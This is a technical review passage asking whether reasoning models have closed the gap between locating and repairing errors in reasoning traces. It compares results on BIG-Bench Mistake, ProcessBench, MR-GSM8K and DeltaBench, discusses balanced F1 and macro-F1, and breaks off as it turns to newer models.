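# Do reasoning models close the error localization gap?

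## What the error localization gap is and how it is measured

In error localization, a checker, which may be a person or a language model, reads the written steps of a solution (a trace) and identifies the step where the reasoning goes wrong. This is a different skill from solving the problem or repairing the solution once the error has been located. In 2023 researchers reported that language models could repair many faulty traces when told where the error was, but could seldom find the error themselves, a shortfall called the error localization gap.

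### The 2023 finding

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, illustrate the task with a model's attempt to put four words in alphabetical order: hypochlorite, ponderosa, phone, credulity. In step 1, the model looks at the first letters. In step 2, it places credulity first and hypochlorite second, and leaves the two words beginning with p for later. In step 3, it compares their second letters. In step 4, it correctly puts phone before ponderosa, but then gives the full order as credulity, phone, ponderosa, omitting hypochlorite. Step 5 gives the final answer, with all four words in the correct order. A checker should therefore identify step 4 as the error, even though the final answer is correct.

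The example comes from BIG-Bench Mistake, a dataset of 2,186 traces that Google's model PaLM 2 wrote for five tasks: word sorting, tracking objects as people swap them, logical deduction, multistep arithmetic, and Dyck languages (closing a string of brackets in the right order). For the first four tasks, at least three people read each trace and marked the first faulty step. They had no special expertise, which the tasks didn't require. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, was between 0.979 and 0.998. A program did most of the labelling for Dyck languages. The tasks are deliberately artificial to leave little room for dispute about where an error is.

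Each of the five models tested saw three worked examples, then had to give the number of the first faulty step or say that there was none. GPT-4 did best, averaging 52.87% over the five tasks when it judged one step at a time with a yes or no. It averaged 39.80% when it read the whole trace and named a step, and 43.40% when the prompt told it to reason in writing about every step. Prompting for written reasoning did not reliably help. With it, GPT-4 answered 90.67% of cases correctly in object tracking and 10.33% in logical deduction.

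Tyen and colleagues then tested repair on its own, using PaLM 2 rather than GPT-4. They told the model where the first error in its own trace was, but not what was wrong. They kept the steps before the error and had the model rewrite the faulty step, with some randomness, until it produced a different step or had tried eight times. The model then finished the trace from there. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure from a randomly chosen step.

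| Task | Faulty traces: error located, yes or no per step (%) | Faulty traces: error located, written reasoning per step (%) | Wrong answers put right from the true location (%) | Wrong answers put right from a random location (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 9.0 | 11.3 | 23.5 | 11.8 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 19.2 | 56.9 | 43.9 | 20.4 |
| Logical deduction | 36.7 | 11.2 | 36.9 | 21.6 |
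| Multistep arithmetic | 2.9 | 22.3 | 18.0 | 10.6 |
| Dyck languages | 6.4 | 17.8 | 18.1 | 5.2 |

All the figures in the table are for PaLM 2. Given the true location of the error, it corrected between 18% and 44% of its wrong answers. A random location helped too, but on most tasks only about half as much. The rewriting also spoiled about 11% of the right answers in word sorting and logical deduction, but none in arithmetic.

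These numbers support a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title. Repair rates of 18% to 44% are not high. With written reasoning, PaLM 2 named the faulty step about as often as it repaired the answer, or more often, on three of the five tasks, but it also raised false alarms, clearing at most half of the traces that contained no error. The two rates are also measured on slightly different sets, since location is scored on traces with a faulty step and repair on traces with a wrong answer. The experiment does show that knowing the error's location helps, because the same model with the same crude method did better when it started from the true step than from a random one.

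Tyen and colleagues simulated checkers of varying accuracy and found that, on most tasks, a checker must be about 60% to 70% accurate for repair to be effective. They also trained a smaller version of PaLM 2 on labelled traces from four tasks and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each of the five tasks. It beat the prompted larger model on four of them, including Dyck languages, where it scored 33.57% against 10.98%. This was an early sign that training could help, though the classifier remained well below the threshold.

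In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review their own answers and then answer again without outside feedback, so the models had to decide for themselves what needed repair. On 200 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. Scores rose only when the researchers used the answer key to stop the models from revising answers that were already right. GPT-4 then reached 97.5% on the word problems, and GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on the multiple-choice questions. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning. They also noted that the request for a review can itself push a model towards a different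 option, which may explain part of the CommonSenseQA drop. Because the experiment scored whole answers, it is only indirect evidence about whether models can locate their errors.

### Kinds of model

All of this predates reasoning models. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 are chat models, which answer without a long reasoning phase, although users can prompt them to write out their steps. Reasoning models have learned to write a long chain of thought before they answer, mostly through reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs). OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples, and most frontier models since then have been reasoning models. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) also counts distilled models as reasoning models. These learn from a reasoning model's outputs and may not have had this reinforcement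 learning themselves.

A critic model is a language model that reads a trace and writes a judgement of it. Chat models and reasoning models can both do this from a prompt alone, and developers can also train a model for it. A process reward model (PRM) is trained to score each step of a trace. Older PRMs give only a number for each step. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models, contrasts such scalar models with generative ones, which write out a critique. It also separates PRMs from outcome reward models, which score the output as a whole. A PRM that writes critiques is in practice very close to a critic.

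### What the tests ask for

A test can require a checker to judge the whole trace, find the first faulty step, or label every step. Scores on these tasks are not interchangeable.

A verdict on the whole trace is the easiest to get right, because a checker can do so without knowing where the error is, or by objecting to a sound step. It is also ambiguous, because a trace can reach the right answer despite a faulty step. BIG-Bench Mistake includes 45 logical deduction traces with correct final answers, and the label counts imply that at least 39 of them contain an error. When GPT-4-Turbo read whole logical deduction traces, its reports of a mistake predicted wrong final answers with a score of 86.46 (an average weighted by how common right and wrong answers were), but it gave the correct location only 21.33% of the time. The 86.46 overstates its ability, since a checker that called every answer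 wrong would have scored 78.

Most tests use the first-error task, in which the checker identifies the earliest faulty step or reports that there is none. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of mathematical solutions with expert labels, stops at the first error because the correctness of later steps can be ambiguous. If a solution gives x = 2 where the correct value is 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but use the wrong number. Whether those later steps count as correct is a matter of convention, so two careful annotators could label them differently without either making a mistake.

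Locating the first error also matters in practice. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models cut a trace at the step they identify as wrong and continue from there. If that step comes after the first error, the error stays in the part they keep, and the new continuation builds on it.

Labelling every step gives more information than naming the first error, and usually a higher score. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a test that uses runs of tool-using agents, the strongest model labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but named the first error in 65.8% of cases. A checker can do well on the step labels by recognising that the late part of a run has gone wrong, without locating the first error.

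The first-error task is also strict, since a checker that names step 5 when the error is in step 4 gets no more credit than one that accepts the whole trace. A lucky guess becomes less likely as traces get longer. In BIG-Bench Mistake, arithmetic traces average 5 steps and Dyck traces average 24.5.

### Balanced F1

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of performance on this task because it depends on how many of the traces contain errors. In an extreme case, PaLM 2 was asked about whole word-sorting traces and responded correctly to all 34 error-free traces but only one of the 266 traces with an error, an accuracy of 11.67%. If the proportions had been reversed, the same behaviour would have produced an accuracy of almost 89%.

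Zheng and colleagues therefore compute accuracy separately on correct and on faulty traces and take the harmonic mean of the two. They call the result simply F1. It is not the F1 common elsewhere in machine learning, which combines precision and recall, so the name balanced F1 is clearer. If *a* is the share of correct traces that the checker accepts, and *b* is the share of faulty traces in which it names the right step, then

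balanced F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

A checker that is right on 90% of correct traces and 30% of faulty ones has an average accuracy of 60%, but its balanced F1 is 2 × 0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 45%. Balanced F1 uses the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two accuracies, so that a checker cannot score well by approving everything or objecting to everything. PaLM 2 in the word-sorting case would have an average accuracy of about 50% and a balanced F1 below 1%.

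*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (September 2026) reports balanced F1 as its main result, along with the two accuracies where the labels allow. The accuracies show whether a checker tends to miss errors or raise false alarms, which F1 alone does not. Balanced F1 is also not directly comparable to the plain accuracies from BIG-Bench Mistake. For example, GPT-4's 44.33% on word sorting becomes a balanced F1 of about 53%.

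### Two readings of "closing the gap"

Closing the gap can mean that reasoning models now find errors well enough for a developer to rely on them to check a trace, or that they find errors as well as they repair them. A model can meet one standard without meeting the other. One that locates 90% of errors and repairs 99% of those it is shown is a good checker but still has a gap, while one that does both equally badly has no gap.

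On the absolute reading, accuracy on BIG-Bench Mistake has risen sharply. Von Recum and colleagues ran reasoning models on it without worked examples. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, scored between 82.7% and 92.0% on four of the tasks and 64.3% on word sorting. Its average is just under 84%, compared with 52.87% for GPT-4 with the most favourable prompt, and is well above the threshold that Tyen and colleagues estimated for useful repair. Von Recum and colleagues compare o3 with GPT-4's weaker whole-trace scores, which makes the advance look bigger. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reused the Dyck traces and found a similar jump, from 8.0% for the chat model GPT-4o to 56.0% for R1 and 55.0% for o3-mini.

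Not every reasoning model shows these gains. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1 did worse than GPT-4 on logical deduction (25.0% against 40.7%) and word sorting (29.2% against 35.0%). The gains also vary by task. von Recum and colleagues tested two versions of the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one that thinks at length and one that does not. On word sorting, the thinking version scored 50.8% and the other 2.8%, but on arithmetic and object tracking their scores were within a percentage point of each other. All these scores warrant some caution because the traces and their labels have been public since 2023, and newer models may have been trained on them.

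The relative reading requires a repair score for the same model on the same traces, but the re-run of BIG-Bench Mistake measured only how well models locate errors. The gap may not have narrowed despite the rise from 53% to 84% in finding errors if repair improved as much. Some comparisons measure both skills in newer models, though most of the evidence since 2023 concerns the absolute reading.

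## Short mathematical solutions with errors marked by experts

In December 2024 the Qwen team at Alibaba released ProcessBench, which applies the first-error task to real mathematics problems, up to Olympiad level, instead of the artificial problems in BIG-Bench Mistake. It gave the first strong evidence that a reasoning model could locate errors far better than the chat models of the time.

### How experts labelled the solutions

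Zheng and colleagues took problems from four public test sets: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (both Olympiad level). Twelve open chat models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, wrote the solutions. Some models put every line in its own paragraph and others ran several steps together, so the researchers had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct divide all the solutions into steps of similar size. Half of the solutions from each test set reached the right final answer.

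The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had to pass an examination before they started. They looked for the earliest step with a wrong calculation, an invalid deduction, a misused concept or a missing justification. They still hesitated over the harder problems, and the researchers gave them the reference solutions, which the models in the main evaluation did not get.

Three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and, if needed, a fifth joined until three gave the same label. The researchers discarded solutions that still lacked three matching labels, about 30% of the total.

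| Subset | Faulty / correct solutions | Average steps, faulty / correct | First three annotators agreed, faulty (%) | First three annotators agreed, correct (%) | Right answer but a faulty step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 207 / 193 | 5.3 / 5.1 | 66.7 | 95.9 | 3.5 |
| MATH | 594 / 406 | 6.8 / 6.0 | 59.4 | 91.9 | 18.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 661 / 339 | 8.9 / 8.7 | 52.8 | 85.0 | 32.2 |
| Omni-MATH | 759 / 241 | 8.6 / 7.4 | 47.8 | 80.1 | 51.8 |

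The first three annotators agreed on only 47.8% of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions. This figure excludes the disputed solutions that were discarded, so agreement across everything the annotators read was even lower. Discarding those solutions made the labels more reliable but probably also removed many of the errors that are hardest to locate. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the selection of problems.

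### An example

One MATH problem asks for the whole number *n* between 0 and 180 for which cos *n*° = cos 568°. The answer is 152. ProcessBench numbers the steps of Qwen2-7B-Instruct's solution from zero. Step 0 correctly uses the fact that the cosine repeats every 360°, and step 1 correctly subtracts 360 from 568 to get 208. Step 2 then wrongly uses the identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ) to turn cos 208° into cos(−28°). The correct identity is cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ. Step 3 correctly replaces cos(−28°) with cos 28°, but the sign is already wrong. The annotators marked step 2.

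The prompt told each model to review the solution paragraph by paragraph. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the same Qwen team, approved steps 0 and 1. It then questioned the symmetry claim and went through several identities that do hold, such as cos(360° − θ) = cos θ, but these didn't show whether the claim was true. Finally it tried θ = 30°, which showed that the claim was false, since cos 150° is −√3/2 and cos 30° is √3/2. QwQ wrote out the correct identity and answered 2.

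Zheng and colleagues picked this critique as an illustration, so it can't be used to estimate how often QwQ succeeds. But it shows how a long reasoning phase can help, because the model had room to flag a step as doubtful, try an approach that failed, and then test the claim with a number.

### The jump in scores

The table gives balanced F1 for two reasoning models, two chat models and the best PRM.

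| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (reasoning) | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o (chat) | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (chat) | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K (PRM) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

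OpenAI's o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, beat GPT-4o by 26 points. Each model had one attempt per solution, so extra attempts don't explain the lead. But the models may differ in more than the reasoning phase, and the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from those other differences.

The evidence from QwQ is weaker than its average score suggests. The main results for the open models use a majority vote over eight attempts, with which QwQ scored 71.5 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model of the same size, scored 49.3. Zheng and colleagues also ran the open models once with greedy decoding, in which a model always takes the most probable next token. QwQ's average then fell to about 49, below the 58.5 of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and only about four points above the 32-billion-parameter chat model. Its accuracy dropped on both faulty and correct solutions, which would happen if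 many runs never reached a usable answer. Greedy decoding may therefore understate what QwQ would achieve in an ordinary single attempt, but most of QwQ's measured lead depended on voting.

The best PRM was a 7-billion-parameter model that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K, a set of step labels from human annotators. The other PRMs averaged between 26.6 and 42.1. One of them, Math-Shepherd, learned from automatic labels based on how often continuations from a step reach the right answer. These labels can be wrong because a model can recover from a bad step or make a mistake after a good one.

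### The fall on harder problems

Every model in the table did worse on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K, but o1-mini lost much less than the others. Its balanced F1 fell by about 11 points, from 93.2 to 82.4. QwQ lost 27 points despite its long reasoning phase, about as many as the chat model GPT-4o, which lost 26.

QwQ was better than the chat models at finding errors in hard problems, but it lost most of that advantage by reporting errors in correct solutions. On OlympiadBench it located the error in 61.4% of faulty solutions, compared with 45.8% for GPT-4o and 38.7% for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. It accepted only 54.6% of the correct solutions, compared with 95.3% on GSM8K. o1-mini located 80.2% of the errors on OlympiadBench and accepted 95.6% of the correct solutions.

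The two chat models have almost the same average F1 but fail in different ways. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted 92.6% of correct OlympiadBench solutions and missed most of the errors. GPT-4o found somewhat more errors but accepted only 58.4% of the correct solutions. The better choice for a developer depends on whether missing errors or rejecting correct solutions does more harm.

### Right answers with faulty steps

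Of the 500 Omni-MATH solutions with a correct final answer, 259 (51.8%) contained a faulty step. The share was 3.5% on GSM8K, which has easier problems, and Zheng and colleagues found that it rose with difficulty for every model that wrote solutions.

Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, give an example of how this can happen. The problem is to minimise (*a*⁴ + *b*⁴ + *c*⁴)(1/*a*⁴ + 1/*b*⁴ + 1/*c*⁴) for positive numbers with *a* + *b* ≤ *c*. The solution assumes that *a* = *b* because the problem is symmetric in *a* and *b*, then sets *c* = 2*a* and gets the correct answer, 297/8. But a symmetric expression can have its minimum where the variables differ. The solution later asserts, without proof, that unequal values give a larger result. A grader who checks only the final answer will pass this solution.

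On Omni-MATH, a checker that only compared final answers with the correct ones would accept 259 of the 759 faulty solutions, about a third. It would reject the other 500 but could not locate their errors. Reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer likewise rewards any faulty reasoning that happens to reach it.

The 51.8% figure counts steps that lacked a necessary justification as well as false statements. Annotators did not record the type of each error, so the figure does not show how many solutions contain a false statement. The solutions also came from fairly weak models. Wu and colleagues looked for such errors in a public dataset of solutions from a 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1, whose compilers had verified only the final answers. A trained critic read each of about 674,000 mathematical entries eight times and reported an error at least six times for 53,700 of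 them. Human experts reviewed 50 of these flagged entries and upheld 88%, which suggests that about 7% of the dataset contains faulty reasoning. This estimate leaves out faults that the critic missed or reported less consistently, and the problems differ from those in Omni-MATH, so comparing the two percentages does not measure improvement.

### Results on MR-GSM8K

*MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a second test with human labels, shows a similar jump on easier material. It contains 2,999 solutions to grade-school problems, all written by one small model, MetaMath-7B. Some problems appear in their original form, some ask for a solution in code, and others are reversed, so that the solver gets the answer and must recover a number from the question. The checker has to judge whether the solution is correct, name the first faulty step and explain the error. The overall score, MR-Score,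 is a weighted combination of the scores on these three tasks.

Without worked examples, o1-preview scored 70.7 and o1-mini 69.2, while GPT-4-Turbo scored 50.5. GPT-4-Turbo was already an ageing baseline, and *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) reports 55.6 for the chat model Qwen2.5-32B, which would reduce the o1 models' lead to about 15 points.

o1-mini outperformed GPT-4-Turbo mainly at locating errors and avoiding false alarms. GPT-4-Turbo rejected 91.8% of the faulty solutions and o1-mini rejected 95.6% of them. But o1-mini identified the step experts had marked as wrong in 67.6% of the faulty solutions, compared with 48.8% for GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo also wrongly rejected about 30% of the correct solutions, compared with about 7% for o1-mini.

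On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, o1-mini located 88.9% of the errors, 21 points more than on MR-GSM8K. The solutions in MR-GSM8K are longer, at 8.3 steps on average, and its reversed problems are unusual. When two MR-GSM8K annotators disagreed, Zeng and colleagues had a supervisor review the case, whereas ProcessBench excluded solutions that remained in dispute. This exclusion may explain some of o1-mini's high score on ProcessBench.

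### Scores since 2024

Small reasoning models soon reached the level of GPT-4o. *DeepCritic* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 averaged about 61 on ProcessBench, and about 69 with a majority vote over eight attempts. Its score on Omni-MATH remained low, at 46.8 without voting.

Wu and colleagues tested larger models in late 2025, also with eight votes. They scored judgements by three standards: identifying the exact step, identifying a step at most one away, or correctly judging whether the solution contained an error. The last column below gives balanced F1, calculated from their accuracies and averaged over the four subsets, because they report a different kind of F1.

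| Model | Exact step (%) | Within one step (%) | Verdict only (%) | Balanced F1, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.7 | 90.4 | 96.2 | 86 |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 84.4 | 89.8 | 95.2 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 83.2 | 89.3 | 96.0 | 86 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.8 | 83.6 | 93.3 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (chat) | 72.1 | 81.0 | 91.5 | 75 |

None of these models beat the 87.9 that o1-mini had reached a year earlier with one attempt. The chat models had improved more. DeepSeek-V3-0324 scored about 13 points higher than GPT-4o had, and the best reasoning models led DeepSeek-V3-0324 by about 11 points, whereas o1-mini had led GPT-4o by 26. The newer reasoning models' scores also fell less on hard problems than QwQ's did. gpt-oss-120b scored about 92 on GSM8K and about 80 on Omni-MATH, a drop close to o1-mini's, so QwQ's steep drop was not typical of reasoning models.

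Most of the remaining failures are in locating the error. gpt-oss-120b misjudged 15.3% of the solutions. In 3.8% of solutions it was wrong about whether there was an error, and in 11.5% it correctly reported an error but named a different step from the annotators. About half of those answers were one step off, which could be due to a disagreement over the label or the division into steps.

Giving the strongest models a reference solution did little to help them. DeepSeek-V3-0324 rose from 72.1% to 74.5% at locating the exact step with the error, but gpt-oss-120b fell from 84.7% to 83.3% and R1-0528 from 83.2% to 82.2%. Not knowing how to solve the problem is therefore probably not what limits these last two models on ProcessBench.

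Wu and colleagues describe performance on ProcessBench as saturated, because most long-reasoning models now detect nearly all the faulty solutions. Scores for locating the exact error are further from 100%, but the top three models are within 1.5 points of one another, so the test no longer ranks them usefully. It can still distinguish weaker checkers. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) uses it to compare small models that answer without a long reasoning phase, including Qwen3-14B, which scores 71.6. Wu and colleagues did not test the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so their results do not show whether those models score above 86. The best models still have room to improve on harder material. On the advanced proofs in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), the top model reaches a balanced F1 of only 65.1 when its reasons and error locations must match those of experts.

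### Limits of the design

ProcessBench solutions are short. Even on OlympiadBench, faulty solutions average about nine steps, and only 9.1% have fifteen or more. Many of the errors occur in the first six steps. A high score on ProcessBench is therefore weak evidence that a model can find one error in a trace of several hundred steps.

The solutions also come from chat models that are now old and weak. Wu and colleagues argue that such models make more elementary errors than reasoning models do. Their expert-labelled test, OPV-Bench, uses summarised solutions from stronger models. On it, gpt-oss-120b named the exact step or correctly accepted the solution in 57.9% of cases, compared with 84.7% on ProcessBench. The stronger models are one possible reason for the drop. Others are that OPV-Bench includes undergraduate problems and that Wu and colleagues mostly sent their annotators solutions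 on which their critic gave inconsistent verdicts. On the school-level part, gpt-oss-120b still reached 79.0%. On the undergraduate part, it accepted only 63.0% of the solutions that the annotators had passed. The annotators tolerated minor gaps in the logic, so some of its rejections may reflect a stricter standard of proof.

All the problems in ProcessBench come from public datasets, and a model that has memorized an answer can spot a wrong result without following the reasoning. Newer models may also have trained on the published labels, as with BIG-Bench Mistake. Every problem has a definite final answer, which excludes proofs, which can be checked only by their reasoning.

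## Long traces written by reasoning models

ProcessBench solutions average fewer than ten steps. Reasoning models write much longer traces, in which they try approaches that fail, check results and retract earlier claims. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could find the errors in such traces. Their result was nearly the opposite of Zheng and colleagues'. The chat model GPT-4-turbo was the best checker on their benchmark, DeltaBench, released in February 2025. o1-mini, which had led ProcessBench by a wide margin, scored about half as high.

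### How DeltaBench works

DeltaBench contains 1,236 traces by three early reasoning models: QwQ-32B-Preview, R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The problems cover mathematics (562), programming (373), physics, chemistry and biology (154), and general reasoning such as logic puzzles (147). The traces average 4,418 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the longest has 13,246.

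Labelling the traces in DeltaBench line by line would have taken too long, so He et al. split each trace at its blank lines and had GPT-4 group the pieces into sections, each covering one sub-task. The average trace has 16 sections. Before labelling, they checked the final answers automatically and selected traces that were likely to contain errors, so DeltaBench has few if any correct traces.

Annotators with master's degrees or doctorates then recorded whether each section contained an error, whether it helped to reach the answer, and whether the model reflected on its earlier work. Three people labelled each trace and two more reviewed it. He and colleagues had some of the work done twice to check consistency, but they give no agreement rate, so it is hard to know how noisy the labels are. For comparison, the first three experts to label the hardest ProcessBench problems agreed on fewer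 than half of the faulty solutions.

He and colleagues illustrate the labelling with a problem about the probability that sides of length 1, *x* and *y* form a triangle, where *x* and *y* are random numbers between 0 and 3. One of the conditions is *x* + *y* > 1. In step 21 of its trace, the model drops this condition on the grounds that two positive numbers always satisfy it. But 0.2 and 0.3, for example, add up to only 0.5. Without the condition, the probability comes out as 5/9 instead of 1/2. The annotators marked section 4 as faulty and step 21 as the start of the error.

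### Macro-F1

A checker reads the whole trace and must list every faulty section. For each trace, precision (*p*) is the share of the flagged sections that are faulty, and recall (*r*) is the share of the faulty sections that the checker flagged. The score for the trace is

F1 = 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*)

and macro-F1 is the average over all traces. Suppose that three of 16 sections are faulty and a checker flags four, including two of the faulty ones. Its precision is 50%, its recall is 67% and its F1 is 57%.

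DeltaBench's score gives partial credit on a faulty trace, unlike balanced F1 on the first-error task. Accepting correct traces accounted for much of o1-mini's lead on ProcessBench, but a checker has almost no chance to earn points that way on DeltaBench.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1 | Macro-F1, mathematics only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo (chat) | 37.4 | 57.2 | 40.8 | 37.6 |
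| GPT-4o-mini (chat) | 35.4 | 49.9 | 37.8 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4o (chat) | 32.5 | 36.5 | 30.9 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (PRM) | 35.0 | 30.3 | 29.2 | 29.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 32.7 | 29.2 | 28.4 | 24.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (chat) | 28.1 | 32.3 | 27.3 | 27.0 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 30.6 | 27.9 | 27.0 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (chat) | 28.6 | 30.1 | 26.7 | 22.3 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 22.9 | 22.9 | 19.9 | 16.7 |
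| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (reasoning) | 18.7 | 17.2 | 16.3 | 13.0 |

The scores at the top of the table differ mostly because of recall. GPT-4-turbo's precision is only about five points higher than GPT-4o's and R1's, but its recall is 21 points higher than GPT-4o's and 28 points higher than R1's. Oddly, GPT-4o-mini, the smaller and cheaper model, beats GPT-4o by seven points. Both facts suggest that a checker does well on DeltaBench partly by flagging more.

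The PRM results support this. For their main results, He and colleagues counted a section as faulty if its PRM score was more than one standard deviation below the average. They also tried a quantile-based cutoff, which flagged many more sections. This raised the macro-F1 of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B from 29.2 to 46.5, higher than GPT-4-turbo's, and that of a Skywork PRM from 2.2 to 23.5. He and colleagues regard these higher F1 scores as inflated, because the quantile cutoff always flags a fixed proportion of sections. But both cutoffs were applied to the same PRM scores, so the F1 scores rose only because the threshold for flagging a section changed.

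### What could explain the conflict with ProcessBench

On DeltaBench's mathematics problems alone, GPT-4-turbo still leads, and o1-preview and o1-mini still trail GPT-4o. DeltaBench's wider range of subjects therefore doesn't explain why its result differs from ProcessBench's.

Asking models for all the errors instead of only the first doesn't explain much either. He et al. also measured how often seven of the models identified the first faulty section, and the order is the same: GPT-4-turbo did so in 57.0% of traces, GPT-4o in 36.9% and R1 in 29.9%. These figures nearly match the models' recall, which suggests that a model got credit for listing the first faulty section even if it had wrongly flagged earlier ones. That would favour GPT-4-turbo, but it wouldn't explain R1's result. R1 identified at least one faulty section in only 40.8% of traces. In the rest, it either found no errors or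 flagged only sections that the annotators had judged correct.

Using sections should, if anything, make the task easier, because many answers that would be one step off on ProcessBench would fall within the right section on DeltaBench. But a section can contain as many as 50 steps, and a checker has to notice one bad step among them.

Length probably matters. R1 and GPT-4o did fairly well on traces of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, but all the critics scored markedly lower on traces of 4,000 to 7,000. The PRMs, which score traces section by section, had steadier but lower scores overall. He and colleagues attribute the critics' decline to the difficulty of judging long outputs. However, harder problems tend to produce longer traces, and longer traces usually have more sections to choose from, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. Length alone also can't explain why chat models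 did better, since every model read the same traces.

### The effect of the prompt

He and colleagues looked into why some models did badly and sorted their failures into three groups. Some models did not follow the instructions, some declared a faulty trace correct, and the rest flagged sound sections or put the error in the wrong place. The models distilled from R1 often solved the problem themselves instead of judging the trace. R1 and o1-preview also had notable trouble with the instructions. o1-preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking tended to assume that a trace was correct without examining it thoroughly. (The analysis contradicts itself on GPT-4o, which in one sentence has more trouble with instructions than R1 and o1-preview, and in another has none.)

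These failures matter to anyone who wants to use the models as checkers. But a model that answers the wrong question, or passes a trace without checking it closely, might still identify the error if a different prompt made it check. Changing the prompt could therefore help some models far more than others.

In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-5 scored an F1 of 47.0 with one prompt and 4.4 with another, which they adapted from DeltaBench's own prompt. The scores come from only 13 DeltaBench traces, which they divided into 2,030 sentences. A pool of ten annotators labeled the 1,171 sentences that made a checkable claim.

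| Prompt for GPT-5 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From BIG-Bench Mistake, yes or no for each sentence | 43.2 | 65.8 | 47.0 |
| From DeltaBench, adapted to sentences | 5.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 |

The prompts differed in more than wording. BIG-Bench Mistake's prompt asks for a decision on every sentence, so GPT-5 couldn't skip most of the trace. DeltaBench's prompt was written for sections, and Chen and colleagues changed it as little as possible. A score of 4.4 is far below what much weaker models achieved on DeltaBench itself, so the adapted prompt probably suited the new task badly. For example, GPT-5 may have listed only the main errors while the annotators marked every wrong sentence, or it may have lost track of the numbering.

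The sample is also very small. With the better prompt, precision ranged from 9% on one trace to 88% on another, so swapping a few traces could have changed the average a lot. The experiment shows that one reasoning model can look almost useless or moderately good on the same traces, depending on the prompt. It doesn't show that R1 or o1-preview would have gained as much from a better prompt in 2025.

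### Errors that the model later retracts

A reasoning model may write something wrong and correct it a few lines later, whereas an error in a short solution usually goes uncorrected. Chen and colleagues describe a DeltaBench trace in which the model works through a calculation digit by digit. It makes a borrowing mistake and gets a "digit" of 10, which is impossible. It then goes back and changes the earlier digits, and does the same whenever another impossible value turns up.

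A reasoning model may make a borrowing mistake and then fix it, so that the mistake no longer affects the answer. According to Chen and colleagues, DeltaBench's labels leave out errors that the model may have corrected later, whereas their own annotators marked them. Flagging such a mistake therefore counts as a false alarm under DeltaBench's labels but as a correct detection under Chen and colleagues' labels.

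Wrong turns that contain no false statement cause a similar problem. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, report that DeltaBench's published scoring program treats a section as faulty if the annotators marked it as either wrong or unhelpful. In the DeltaBench paper, however, He and colleagues describe their metric as covering only faulty sections. If that program produced their scores, a section in which a model tries a valid method, gets nowhere and drops it may count as an error. A checker that takes the instruction literally and lists only incorrect sections would then miss it, and one that flags anything doubtful would do better. This would again favor GPT-4-turbo.

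Missing labels for retracted errors can't fully explain the low scores. They would lower a checker's precision by turning some correct flags into false alarms, but R1's main weakness was its recall of 29%. Successful corrections are also fairly uncommon in these traces. He and colleagues found that 67.8% of traces contained no reflection that led to the right answer. Counting unhelpful sections as errors could lower recall, but it is unclear by how much.

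### Newer models

Wang and colleagues ran three newer reasoning models on nearly all of DeltaBench, using its scoring rules but their own prompt. They left out ten of the longest traces, for which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 returned empty responses.

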